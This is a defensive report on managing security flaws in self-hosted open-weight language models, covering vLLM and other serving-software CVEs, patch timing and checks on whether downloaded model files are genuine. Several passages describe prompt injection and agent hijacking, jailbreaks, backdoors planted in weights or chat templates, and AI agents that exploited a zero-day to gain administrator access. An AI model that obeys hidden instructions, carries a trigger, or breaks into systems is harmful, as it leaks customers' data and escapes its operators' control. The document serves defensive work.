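# Vulnerability management and domain evaluation for open-weight AI models in deployment

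## What does an organisation take on when it runs an open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Well-known examples of open-weight models are the language models Kimi and DeepSeek from China, Llama from Meta and gpt-oss from OpenAI. With commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude, the vendor keeps the weights and customers use the model through an online service.

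When an organisation (the adopter) uses a commercial vendor's model in its products or operations, the vendor's staff patch the servers, filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw versions that turn out badly. An adopter that downloads an open-weight model receives a set of files and has to do nearly all of this work itself. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for company lawyers, lists access controls, machine maintenance, usage monitoring, content safeguards and vulnerability management (finding and fixing security flaws) among the duties that shift to the adopter, along with legal compliance that a vendor's terms might otherwise help with.

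An open-weight model also comes with less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. An adopter can therefore inspect every weight in the model without knowing what data it was trained on.

### Why adopters choose open weights

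*The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists lower costs, data privacy and greater control as advantages of open-weight models. According to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, a November 2026 report by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures put the average price of a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process and generate) at about $0.13 for open models and $0.70 for commercial ones. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which sells commercial models, so it has little motive to favour open ones.

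An organisation that uses a host pays per token, but one that runs the model on its own machines pays for them whether or not they are busy. If the machines are idle half the time, each token costs twice as much. Idle time appears to be common. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), a small survey with 102 respondents, 81% of the enterprises running AI in production said the processors they use sit idle at least half the time.

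An organisation that runs an open-weight model can keep prompts and data inside its own systems instead of sending them to a third party, as it would with a commercial model. Cooley considers this privacy a principal advantage for anyone holding regulated or commercially sensitive information. The organisation also controls the model, so it can alter it to suit its work and keep using the same version for as long as it likes.

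The best recent measure of uptake comes from Databricks, a data-platform company whose gateway relays requests from business applications to many models. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of the tokens passing through the gateway rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. The data cover more than 10,000 organisations (Le Monde Informatique, *IA en entreprise*, 2026).

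That figure is a share of traffic, which a few heavy users can change substantially. *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (Constellation Research, 2026) reports that open-weight models carried 29% of tokens on a similar gateway run by Vercel in June 2026, but only about one in eight enterprise customers ran such a model in production. Token counts also don't show who operates the machines. In August, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reported that these models were still far from the norm in enterprises, though more popular in highly regulated industries.

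### One request through a self-hosted system

An insurer might self-host a model, meaning it runs the model on machines it controls, whether owned or rented. A claims handler might then paste in a customer's long letter and ask for a summary.

An organisation that runs an open-weight model needs serving software, such as vLLM or Ollama, to load the weights into the memory of its graphics processors and answer requests. Memory is the main constraint. A model with N weights stored at b bits each occupies N × b / 8 bytes, so 100 billion weights at the usual 16 bits take up 200 gigabytes. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open-weight models range from under 1 billion weights to nearly 3 trillion.

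Quantisation makes the model smaller by storing its weights at lower numerical precision. In one common 4-bit scheme, the software divides the weights into small blocks, keeps a scale factor s for each block, and replaces each weight w with the whole number q between −8 and 7 that brings s × q closest to w. The 100-billion-weight model then needs about 50 gigabytes, plus a little for the scale factors. This rounding slightly changes nearly every weight, so the insurer may be running a version that the developer never tested.

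The insurer may also have fine-tuned the model, training it further on old claims so that its summaries follow house style. In Menlo's report, only 10% of AI developers did any such training in 2026, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which even well-meant fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe as released.

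When the claims handler presses the button, the insurer's application combines the letter with its standing instructions and passes both to a guardrail, which is a separate filter or model. The guardrail might mask bank details or block an obviously abusive request. The serving software then splits the text into tokens and runs them through the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. Another guardrail checks the summary, then the application displays it and writes a log entry.

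The model processes the insurer's instructions and the customer's letter as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give priority to the operator's instructions, but nothing in the calculation enforces that priority, so a sentence a fraudster hides in the letter may control the answer. The damage is limited if the model only writes a summary, but if it can also use tools to open claim files or approve payments, the hidden sentence can trigger a real transaction. Security researchers call this agent hijacking.

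### Who does which job

As a middle option between using the commercial service and running an open-weight model on its own servers, the insurer can buy access to the model from a cloud host. Cooley points out that such hosts may offer support, contractual protection and established security controls, but that the adopter then has another supplier to supervise and must again send its data outside the organisation.

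| Task | Commercial model | Open-weight model run by a cloud host | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching the serving software | Vendor | Host | Adopter |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Vendor, plus any filters the adopter adds | Host or adopter, depending on the contract | Adopter |
| Monitoring use | Vendor for misuse of its service; adopter for its own application | Host for its service, as far as the contract goes; adopter for the rest | Adopter |
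| Testing the model | Vendor in general; adopter for its own field | Developer before release; adopter for its own field and for the host's version | Developer before release; adopter for the copy it actually runs |
| Deciding on updates | Vendor, sometimes with fixed versions and advance notice | Host chooses what to offer; adopter chooses among those versions or moves elsewhere | Adopter |

The host's column is the least certain because hosting contracts vary widely. If an adopter assumes its host filters harmful output but the host supplies only computing power, the adopter has no filter. The adopter appears throughout the testing row because no vendor knows what a good claims summary looks like at this insurer.

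What the adopter gains and loses is clearest with updates. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of its commercial model GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and, in outside evaluations, encouraged self-harm, and the company then went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which the company could not have recalled because no one can reach the copies already on other people's machines. A GPT-4o customer could receive both the bad update and the fix without doing anything, while a self-hosting adopter gets neither unless it acts. Commercial customers can reduce the vendor's control over when their model changes by fixing their deployment to one version where the vendor allows it, but as NVIDIA's *Do you have to run your own model to freeze AI behavior?* (2026) observes, this still depends on the vendor keeping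 that version available.

The extra work may deter some developers from putting open models into production. In a May 2026 survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 51% of those using open models had them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models. Between small businesses and large enterprises, the closed-model rate rose from 54% to 73%, while the open-model rate rose only from 53% to 57%. SlashData links the gap to difficulties with deployment, scaling and maintenance, but it could also arise if developers use free models for more of their experiments.

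### The Microsoft and NVIDIA white paper

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint white paper on this transfer of duties. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, and Markovic (2026) gives the fullest account in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. The two companies sort the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias), which they divide into 30 narrower risk types.

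Their central claim is that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk". Risk depends on the model, how an organisation uses it and the safeguards around it. Commercial and open-weight models can both leak personal data or give biased advice. On this account, they differ in who supplies the controls, since commercial models frequently come with guardrails and monitoring, while open-weight models often come as files alone.

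Casper and colleagues agree that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it is trained to refuse, work on both kinds of model. But they consider the attack surface of open-weight models larger, because anyone can modify the weights or switch off the filters, and because copies spread irreversibly. Much of this concerns what strangers do with their own copies, which is a serious problem for society but a smaller one for the insurer, because a stranger would have to break into its systems to alter its copy.

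Openness still creates direct risks for the insurer. Several parties may have handled the weights before they arrived, and any of them could have made changes. An attacker can also download the same model and practise attacks in private before trying them on the insurer. The white paper's claim therefore holds for adopters if "alone" is read strictly, but it does not mean that the two kinds of model are equally exposed.

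Microsoft and NVIDIA both have a financial interest in the answer. They offer NVIDIA's open models through Microsoft's Foundry service, and *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs* (Salvator, 2026) reports that they expanded this offering in November 2026. NVIDIA sells the processors on which adopters run such models. In September it acquired Hugging Face, the site from which most enterprises download them, for nearly $13 billion, according to Gillin. Microsoft hosts an open letter in favour of open weights. A finding that openness is not the decisive risk suits both companies. The list of risks is still a useful checklist, and the warning that adopters must supply their own controls is unlikely to encourage downloads, although it could help Microsoft sell its security products.

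### Ordinary vulnerability management

The five categories describe what can go wrong but are less useful for fixing it. For that, security teams have an older routine that they developed for conventional software: inventory, discovery, severity rating, fix and verification.

Inventory means knowing what the organisation runs. For a self-hosted model, it should record the version of the serving software, the exact weights and their source, any quantisation or fine-tuning, and the guardrails. Among enterprises that answered the question in VentureBeat's survey, 27% could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, or did not know. An organisation in that position cannot tell whether a newly published flaw affects it.

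An organisation discovers vulnerabilities through its own tests and public warnings. A reported flaw in a product normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, made up of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. The American non-profit MITRE started the scheme in 1999 so that vendors, researchers and customers could be sure they were talking about the same flaw. Scanning tools compare the organisation's inventory with the published list and report matches.

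To judge how urgent a flaw is, an organisation can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which is still widely used, scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, from 4.0 to 6.9 medium, from 7.0 to 8.9 high, and from 9.0 upwards critical. The base score depends on a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs an account or a user's cooperation, and how badly it damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. A flaw scores 9.8 if anyone on the network can exploit it easily, without an account or help from a user, and gain full control of the affected program. The score drops to 8.8 if the attacker first needs an ordinary user account, and to 8.4 if no account is needed but the attack only works from the machine itself.

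These numbers rate the flaw without accounting for where the software is installed. The insurer might reasonably fix a 7.5 on the server behind its public website before a 9.8 on an isolated test machine. CVSS includes additional questions for adjusting the score to local conditions, but the organisation has to answer them itself.

The fix is usually a newer version of the software. If none exists yet, the team can disable the affected function or cut off access to it. After either step, the team scans again or repeats the attack to confirm that the flaw is gone.

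### The software, the file and the behaviour

How much of this routine carries over depends on where the flaw lies, because flaws that cause the same harm can need repairs with almost nothing in common. Suppose customers' medical details have leaked from the insurer's system. An attacker may have used a programming error in the serving software. The model file may have contained malicious code that ran when the software loaded it. Or the model, running exactly as its weights specify, may have followed an instruction hidden in a customer's letter and put the details into an outgoing email.

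The usual patching routine applies unchanged to the serving software. The software has a version number, a flaw in it may have a CVE, and a programmer can fix the faulty code. The adopter's main difficulty is learning about the fix and installing it quickly.

The risk with the model file is that someone has tampered with it. Some file formats can carry program code alongside the model's weights, and a person who repackages a model can also change the weights themselves. A patch cannot fix a tampered file, so the adopter has to discard it and obtain a genuine copy. Because the adopter must be able to recognise a genuine copy, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise establishing a file's origin before testing how the model behaves.

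The usual vulnerability management routine works least well for flaws in a model's learned behaviour. This behaviour arises from billions of weights together, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. CVSS scores rate what an attacker gains from a flaw that is either present or absent, whereas a jailbreak may succeed on only one attempt in twenty. The available remedies are to train the model further, replace it, put a guardrail around it, or remove tools it could use to do damage, and each may leave the flaw partly in place.

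Verification becomes statistical. If a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate p could still be about 1%, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence (from solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05). This bound covers only the kinds of attack the tester tried. Commercial vendors face the same difficulty with their own models, but they can make a repair once for all their customers.

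Some flaws fall into more than one of these categories. A backdoor, for example, is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain input. It reaches the adopter inside the model file, but it consists of ordinary-looking weights, so a scanner that searches the file for malicious code will not find it. Markovic describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a small open model using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the model ran inside a coding assistant and encountered the trigger, it handed over a project's credentials. Keeping the serving software up to date would not have prevented this.

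## How are flaws in the software that runs the model found and patched?

Patching usually starts with an advisory, a notice in which a program's maintainers describe a flaw and list the affected versions. Serving software is unusual because it changes quickly and because just loading a model can trigger some of its flaws.

Outside researchers find many of these flaws by reading the source code. They normally report a flaw privately to the maintainers, who prepare a fix and publish an advisory on the project's page on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. The advisory can then take days to reach the databases that scanning tools read. *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), from the security company Sysdig, gives the dates for a flaw in LMDeploy, a serving program from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The project's advisory appeared on 18 April 2026, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability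 Database (NVD) on 20 April, and an entry in GitHub's main advisory database on 21 April. A team that watched the project's page could have started work three days before a team that relied on GitHub's main database.

### A critical flaw in vLLM

On 2 February 2026, vLLM's maintainers published CVE-2026-22778, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a server by sending it a link to a specially made video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' advisory, lists its severity as 9.8. Versions from 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 contain the flaw, and version 0.14.1 fixes it.

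The attack combines two errors. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error message that revealed where some of the program's data was stored in memory. Operating systems randomise these locations so that attackers cannot predict them. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, the leak cut the possible guesses from 4 billion to about eight. The other error was in a video decoder, which could write data past the end of its allotted memory. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* traces the decoder to FFmpeg, a video library bundled with OpenCV, an image-processing library that vLLM uses. An adopter that read a warning about FFmpeg would have had little reason to connect it to its language model unless its inventory listed the components inside vLLM.

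This flaw exposes only servers running a model that accepts video. The insurer's letter summariser is therefore safe from it, but a model that assessed customers' videos of damaged cars would be exposed. By default, vLLM requires no login. Setting an API key (a secret code sent with each request) did not help, because one route into the server processed the request before checking the key.

On the day of the advisory, the insurer's team should look up which machines run an affected version and which of those serve a video model. Machines with text-only models can wait for the next routine update. On the others, the team installs 0.14.1 or, if it can't do that at once, switches off video input, as OX Security recommends. It then restarts the service and checks the running program's version number, because a server keeps running the old code until it is restarted. The team also needs to find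 out whether anyone broke in before the fix. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) includes an assessment by the American cybersecurity agency CISA from a day after publication. CISA knew of no attacks, but judged that attackers could automate one and would gain total control.

Version 0.14.1 fixed only part of the leak. *CVE-2026-54236* (2026), published on 22 June by OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, reports that vLLM still leaked memory addresses in some error messages. The developers had cleaned up the messages on certain routes out of the server and missed others. A team that checked the February fix by repeating the original attack would not have found the remaining leak. Without the decoder error, the leak has a severity score of only 5.3, and the developers closed it in 0.23.1rc0, a preview of version 0.23.1.

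### Flaws that act when a model loads

Logins and firewalls protect a server against hostile requests, but some flaws take effect before the server has accepted any. Some models need their own code as well as weights, and their developers store both together on Hugging Face. vLLM's `trust_remote_code` setting controls whether it may run this code, but in several versions, turning the setting off did not reliably stop the code from running.

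CVE-2026-22807 is a flaw that made vLLM run code from the model's repository during start-up, regardless of the operator's settings. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026), an entry in the database of Croatia's computer emergency team, lists versions from 0.10.1 until 0.14.0 as affected. An attacker who can influence the repository or folder from which the server loads its model can exploit the flaw without access to the server.

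CVE-2026-41523 arose because vLLM's developers wrote a security check as an assertion, a statement that Python programmers use to catch their own mistakes. Python skips assertions in optimised mode, so code in a malicious model could run on any server with that mode switched on. NVD lists 0.22.0 as the fixed version.

Red Hat sells a packaged version of vLLM, and its *CVE-2026-4944* describes a flaw in the vLLM code for two model types, NemotronVL and KimiK25. A hardcoded value in that code allowed repository code to run even if the operator had explicitly forbidden it. Adopters running other models were not affected, even with the same vLLM version and settings.

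In late May, Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *CVE-2026-4944* (2026), which attributes this flaw to incomplete repairs of two earlier ones, including CVE-2026-22807. It lists version 0.14.1, which adopters installed in February to close the video flaw, as vulnerable. Two months earlier, OSV's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) had described what appears to be the same flaw and listed 0.18.0 as the fixed version. A team that searched only for the later number could have missed the earlier warning.

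CVE-2026-22807 and CVE-2026-4944 both score 8.8 instead of 9.8 because someone at the adopting organisation has to load the malicious model. This requirement does little to reduce the risk where staff try new models every week.

### Why the choice of model matters

Serving software contains separate code for many kinds of model, such as code that prepares images in the format a model requires or parses its tool calls. An adopter's choice of model therefore also determines which of this code runs.

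By 23 October 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* listed 37 advisories for that year, and about 16 of them concern the handling of images, video or audio. Several each apply to a single model family. A short request to a server running Qwen's vision models could raise the server's memory use sixfold. The code for MiMo-V2-Omni fetched web addresses and local files without the safety checks that vLLM's developers had added elsewhere after three earlier advisories. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, describes another such case, in which attackers without a login could exhaust the memory of a server running Nemotron-VL.

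Whether a flaw affects an adopter can also depend on which copy of the model they run. One advisory on GitLab's list concerns GGUF, a common file format for quantised models. An error in the code that expands the compressed weights could leave old data in the graphics processor's memory, possibly including data from another user's request. An adopter running the same model at full precision would not have used that code.

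An adopter that needs only text can therefore avoid many of these flaws by choosing a text-only model. But counting advisories is a poor way to compare similar models, because popular models attract more researchers and a model without advisories may be one that nobody has examined.

A new model can also force a software upgrade, because a version of vLLM released before the model's design existed has no code for running it. The adopter then has to install a later version and accept everything else that changed. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0*, which includes a major effort to speed up the model Kimi-K3, contains 584 sets of code changes from 270 contributors. Between early February and 22 September 2026, vLLM went from version 0.14 to 0.30, roughly one numbered release every two weeks. Such an upgrade closes old flaws and may introduce new ones. An adopter that wants only a security fix may likewise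 have to take months of unrelated changes with it, some of which could alter the model's answers.

### One weakness in several programs

Switching to a different serving program may not remove a flaw, because these projects copy code from one another. Lumelsky (2025), in *ShadowMQ*, traced one weakness through several of them for the security company Oligo. Serving software that spreads its work over several processes or machines passes messages between them. The affected programs accepted messages from anyone who could connect and unpacked them with pickle, a Python format that can run code during unpacking, so an attacker who connected could run code on the server.

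The Oligo team first noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. It then found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and SGLang, another widely used serving program. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

Meta and Modular replaced pickle with safer formats. NVIDIA added a cryptographic check on each message, and vLLM's developers switched the default to a newer engine that does not have the flaw. In November 2025, Lumelsky reported that SGLang's fixes were incomplete and that Microsoft's research program Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. Known weaknesses of this kind can persist without a CVE number, in which case scanners that rely on the CVE list miss them.

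The harm this weakness can do depends on the network. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), which reproduces vLLM's account, an attacker who had taken over the primary machine could exploit the weakness to take over the others in the same deployment. Such an attack is serious, but it requires an earlier break-in or a way to redirect traffic inside the network.

The same pattern reappeared in October 2026 in LMCache, an add-on that speeds up servers such as vLLM. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) gives a severity of 9.8 and reports that no fixed version existed on 7 October. By default, LMCache's separate cache server is safe from outside attack because it accepts connections only from its own machine. But the project's example configuration for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, opens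 the server to every connected network, so adopters who copied it were exposed. JFrog, the security company that found the flaw, advised operators to limit connections to the local machine or a trusted internal network until a fix appeared.

### How quickly attackers act

Because of a flaw listed as CVE-2026-33626, LMDeploy fetched images from any web address a user supplied without checking whether the address pointed to the adopter's internal systems. Outsiders could therefore use the model server to explore a network they could not reach directly.

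Sysdig set up a honeypot, a decoy server running a vulnerable version of the software, shortly after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared there. The attacker spent eight minutes probing for cloud credentials, databases and administrative functions. No attack code was public at the time, and Sysdig concludes that the advisory contained enough detail to write some. Sysdig adds that a language model could write attack code from such an advisory. This is plausible, but Sysdig did not show that this attacker used one.

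A 30-day patch cycle is far too slow for this. If a team installs updates every T hours and advisories arrive at random points in the cycle, the chance that the next update comes within t hours of an advisory is t / T, for t smaller than T. With a 30-day cycle (T = 720) and t = 12.5, the chance is 1.7% and the average wait is 15 days. Weekly updates raise the chance to 7%, and daily updates raise it to 52%.

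The 12.5-hour figure depends on the starting point. Sysdig does not count from the project's own advisory of 18 April because people cannot easily search for such notices. The attack came about 84 hours after that advisory. Daily updates would have been in time, but monthly updates would still have been too late in 88% of cases.

This was one attack on one decoy, so it doesn't show how many real servers attackers reached, and Sysdig sells tools for detecting such attacks. Still, someone attacked LMDeploy within a day, even though it has only about a tenth of the GitHub following of vLLM or Ollama. When Sysdig published its findings, the flaw wasn't in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, so a team that makes emergency repairs only for flaws in that catalogue would not have rushed to fix this one.

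Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a fix is available, and no patching schedule can prevent that. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that AI agents gained administrator access this way through a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images.

### How many servers are within reach

Lumelsky reported in November 2025 that thousands of the connections involved in ShadowMQ were open to the public internet. The Oligo team counted them by searching for the distinctive bytes that the messaging library involved, ZeroMQ, sends when a connection begins.

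This method finds any program that uses ZeroMQ, including many unrelated to AI, and doesn't test whether the program is vulnerable. Only some of the connections clearly belonged to working model servers, so the total overstates the number of exposed model servers by an unknown amount. The search also missed servers that exposed only their ordinary web interface, through which attackers could reach the vLLM video flaw and the LMDeploy flaw. An adopter can learn much more about its own servers by scanning its internet addresses from outside.

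### Defences

Sysdig warns that organisations often install model-serving programs outside the normal security review and do not scan them until well after a flaw becomes public. These programs may also be bundled into other products. NVD's entry for CVE-2026-41523, a flaw in vLLM, lists Red Hat AI Inference Server and Red Hat OpenShift AI among the affected products. Red Hat added links to its own fixes on 7 July, 15 days after the entry appeared, so its customers had to watch for a different date than people who installed vLLM directly.

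The table lists some of what the insurer would have found by the end of October if it had installed vLLM 0.14.1 in February and not updated it.

| Flaw | What can happen | Which deployments | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-27893, apparently also CVE-2026-4944 | Code from a model's repository runs against the operator's instructions | Those loading NemotronVL or KimiK25 models | 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-41523 | A malicious model runs code on the server | Those using Python's optimised mode | 0.22.0 |
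| CVE-2026-48746 | Outsiders use the model without the API key | Those relying on vLLM's own key check | 0.22.0 |
| CVE-2026-54236 | Error messages reveal memory addresses | Those using certain routes that the first repair missed | 0.23.1rc0 |
| CVE-2026-116177 | Requests exhaust the server's memory | Those serving Nemotron-VL | 0.25.0 |

The inventory also needs to record what the server actually loaded. According to another advisory on GitLab's list, vLLM could load code, weights or image-processing components from a different revision of a model than the operator had specified.

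**Authentication.** Every server should require a login, including those on the internal network, but the serving software's own check may not be enough. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) rates the severity of a bypass of vLLM's API key at 9.1. The bypass worked in every version from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0. Corgea's *vLLM*, a copy of the advisory, adds that servers behind a standards-compliant web server such as nginx were not affected. If a web server in front of vLLM also checks logins, an error in vLLM's check does not by itself open the model to everyone.

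The model server should run without administrator rights, on its own part of the network, and hold only the credentials it needs. The insurer's server can summarise a letter from its text alone, without a password for the whole claims database. Machines that share a model should exchange messages over a private network that no other system can join.

Sysdig recommends blocking model servers' outbound access by default, except to the storage that holds the models and the system that collects logs. If the adopter downloads and checks a model, then keeps it in internal storage, the server never has to contact Hugging Face, and attackers have fewer ways to bring in hostile code through a flaw such as CVE-2026-22807. The server can no longer fetch images from links, however, so the application has to upload them itself.

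However, a network firewall does not filter traffic that stays within one machine, and some of the LMDeploy attacker's requests targeted databases on the model server, so those databases need their own logins. Sysdig also advises adopters on Amazon's cloud to require the newer version of the service that issues temporary credentials, because that version rejects the simple requests that this flaw allows.

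The insurer should decide in advance who may take the summariser offline at night in an emergency and which functions it can switch off separately. When an urgent advisory arrives, the team first blocks access or disables the vulnerable function, which may take minutes. If there is no fix, the function stays off. Otherwise, the team installs the fix on one machine, runs a short set of sample letters to check that the summaries still look right, and updates the rest. Fuller regression tests can wait until all the machines are patched.

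Patching a flaw does not remove an attacker who has already used it to break in. On 8 November 2026, an intruder who had broken in through a flaw in SGLang could observe requests on a server at NEAR AI, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder then downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents. The server used confidential computing, a hardware protection that prevents the machine's owner from reading the data being processed. This did not stop the intruder, because the flaw was in software running inside the protected area.

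NEAR AI installed a fix on all its servers and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers, which suggests the developers had not yet released a patch. NEAR AI also ended all active sessions, took its old chat service offline and replaced its credentials, including two customers' API keys that had been exposed in logs. The account details came from a system behind that chat service, which NEAR AI had already marked for retirement. The 18 agents were on an older deployment that it had kept running.

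## How can an organisation check that a downloaded model is genuine and untampered?

Up-to-date serving software will also run a tampered model, so the adopter has to check the files it downloads. Suppose the insurer wants a small, 4-bit version of a well-known model, already fine-tuned for insurance documents. The original developer has published only the full-size general model. Someone else has fine-tuned it on insurance texts, and a third person has quantised the result and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that still includes the original developer's name. The insurer downloads the quantised version.

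Any of these people could have planted a backdoor, and so could anyone who broke into their accounts. Casper and colleagues note that such chains of modification and redistribution often cross several countries. The model can also become less safe without an attacker. Markovic reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that fine-tuning, compressing or merging models (combining the weights of several) can weaken their built-in protections without reducing their performance. The insurer could not detect this by checking that the model still writes good summaries.

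The download contains more than weights. A model repository may also hold documentation, configuration files, Python code and templates, according to *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI*. A chat template arranges the operator's instructions and the user's message into the single text that the model reads. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* tests backdoors in the templates inside GGUF files on eighteen models from seven families, and calls templates a blind spot in current defences. Such an attack does not change the weights, so examining them would not reveal it. But a template is readable text, and the insurer's engineers can compare it with the developer's original in a few minutes.

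### Hashes and signatures

The simplest check is to compare cryptographic hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same number, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If the downloaded file's hash matches the one the developer published, the file is identical to the developer's original.

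A hash check is only as reliable as the published hash. If the hash appears on the same page as the file, an intruder who replaces one can replace the other. A hash from a separate source, such as the developer's own website, is better evidence. The insurer should also record the hash so that it can later check whether anyone has altered its internal copy.

A digital signature shows who published a file. The developer computes the signature from the file's hash using a secret private key, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. An intruder who takes over the developer's Hugging Face account cannot produce a valid signature for a replacement file without the private key.

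A model usually consists of many files. In the format NVIDIA uses on NGC, its model hub, a manifest lists every file with its hash, and one signature covers the whole bundle. An attacker therefore cannot combine genuine weights with an altered configuration file without invalidating the signature.

The adopter must also know whose key it is using. NVIDIA's format accepts keys from a company's own certification system, self-signed certificates, and Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity so the signer doesn't have to manage a long-term key. With a self-signed certificate, no one else has vouched for the signer's identity. If the insurer trusts whatever key arrives with the download, an attacker can sign an altered model with their own key, so the insurer has to decide beforehand which keys or identities it accepts.

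*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), proposes signing as a way to establish trust between model producers and users. There appears to be no published count of how many leading open-weight developers sign their releases. NVIDIA signs models on NGC and says it also signs every model in NIM, its packaged serving software. When a model in NIM comes from another developer, NVIDIA's signature authenticates the package, not the original release.

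A valid signature covers the numbers in a model file, but it is no evidence that the model behaves well. A developer may have trained the model on poisoned data without noticing, and a malicious publisher can sign a model it has backdoored. The signature can still help indirectly in judging behaviour, because everyone who verified the same release has the same file. If other users find a flaw in it, the insurer knows that its own copy has the flaw too.

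### File formats and malware scans

Many older model files use pickle, a format that can run code when the file is loaded. Safetensors is safer because it stores a short description of each block of weights followed by the numbers themselves, and loading it runs no code from the file. But the same repository may also include Python code that the serving software runs at load time, and the adopter has to block or review that code separately.

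A malware scanner searches the files for code that looks malicious. Hugging Face scans its repositories for malware, dangerous pickle files and exposed passwords or keys. The *Primer* regards a clean result as useful but not sufficient grounds for trusting a model. One reason is that a repository's owner can replace a file after the scan, so an adopter should download an exact revision instead of the latest version. Microsoft scans prominent models in its own catalogue but warns that no scan detects every malicious action, according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*.

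How much these checks help depends on where the change happened.

| What happened | Developer's hash | Developer's signature | Malware scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the weights during the download | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it |
| An intruder replaced the weights in the developer's Hugging Face account | Detects it if the hash came from elsewhere | Detects it unless the intruder also has the private key | Misses it |
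| A stranger put malicious code into a pickle copy | None exists for this copy | None exists for this copy | May detect it |
| A stranger backdoored a fine-tuned version | None exists for this version | None exists for this version | Misses it |
| The developer's own release contains a backdoor | Matches anyway | Valid anyway | Misses it |

### Tracing a model's ancestry

The insurer's quantised insurance model differs from the original in nearly every weight even if nobody has tampered with it, so the original's hash and signature cannot verify it. The insurer can avoid part of this problem by downloading the developer's full-precision release, verifying it and quantising it in-house, so that it knows exactly what changed. If it needs the stranger's fine-tuned version, it has to find out who made it and what they made it from.

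A bill of materials lists what went into a model. It can include the base weights, the training data, and any other models that generated training examples or graded answers. It is most useful after someone finds a flaw in a base model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that flaws can spread widely when a few base models underlie many applications. An organisation that has a bill of materials for each model it deploys can quickly find out which ones descend from the flawed base model. But the publisher writes the list, and may leave things out or not know about them.

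Technical comparison can provide some independent evidence. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another company trains it further. They chose NVIDIA's Nemotron models because NVIDIA documents which of them started from the weights of Qwen, a model family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They used a tool from Cisco to compare the models' weights and one from the company VAIL to compare their responses to fixed inputs.

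For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of the 100 most similar models in VAIL's catalogue were Qwen models. Qwen models make up 14.9% of the catalogue. On average, they made up 28.1% of the 100 most similar models for Nemotron models with Qwen weights, 20.4% for those with NVIDIA's own weights, and 3.9% for those with weights from Meta's Llama. Cisco's tool ranked the three groups in the same order, using a smaller catalogue.

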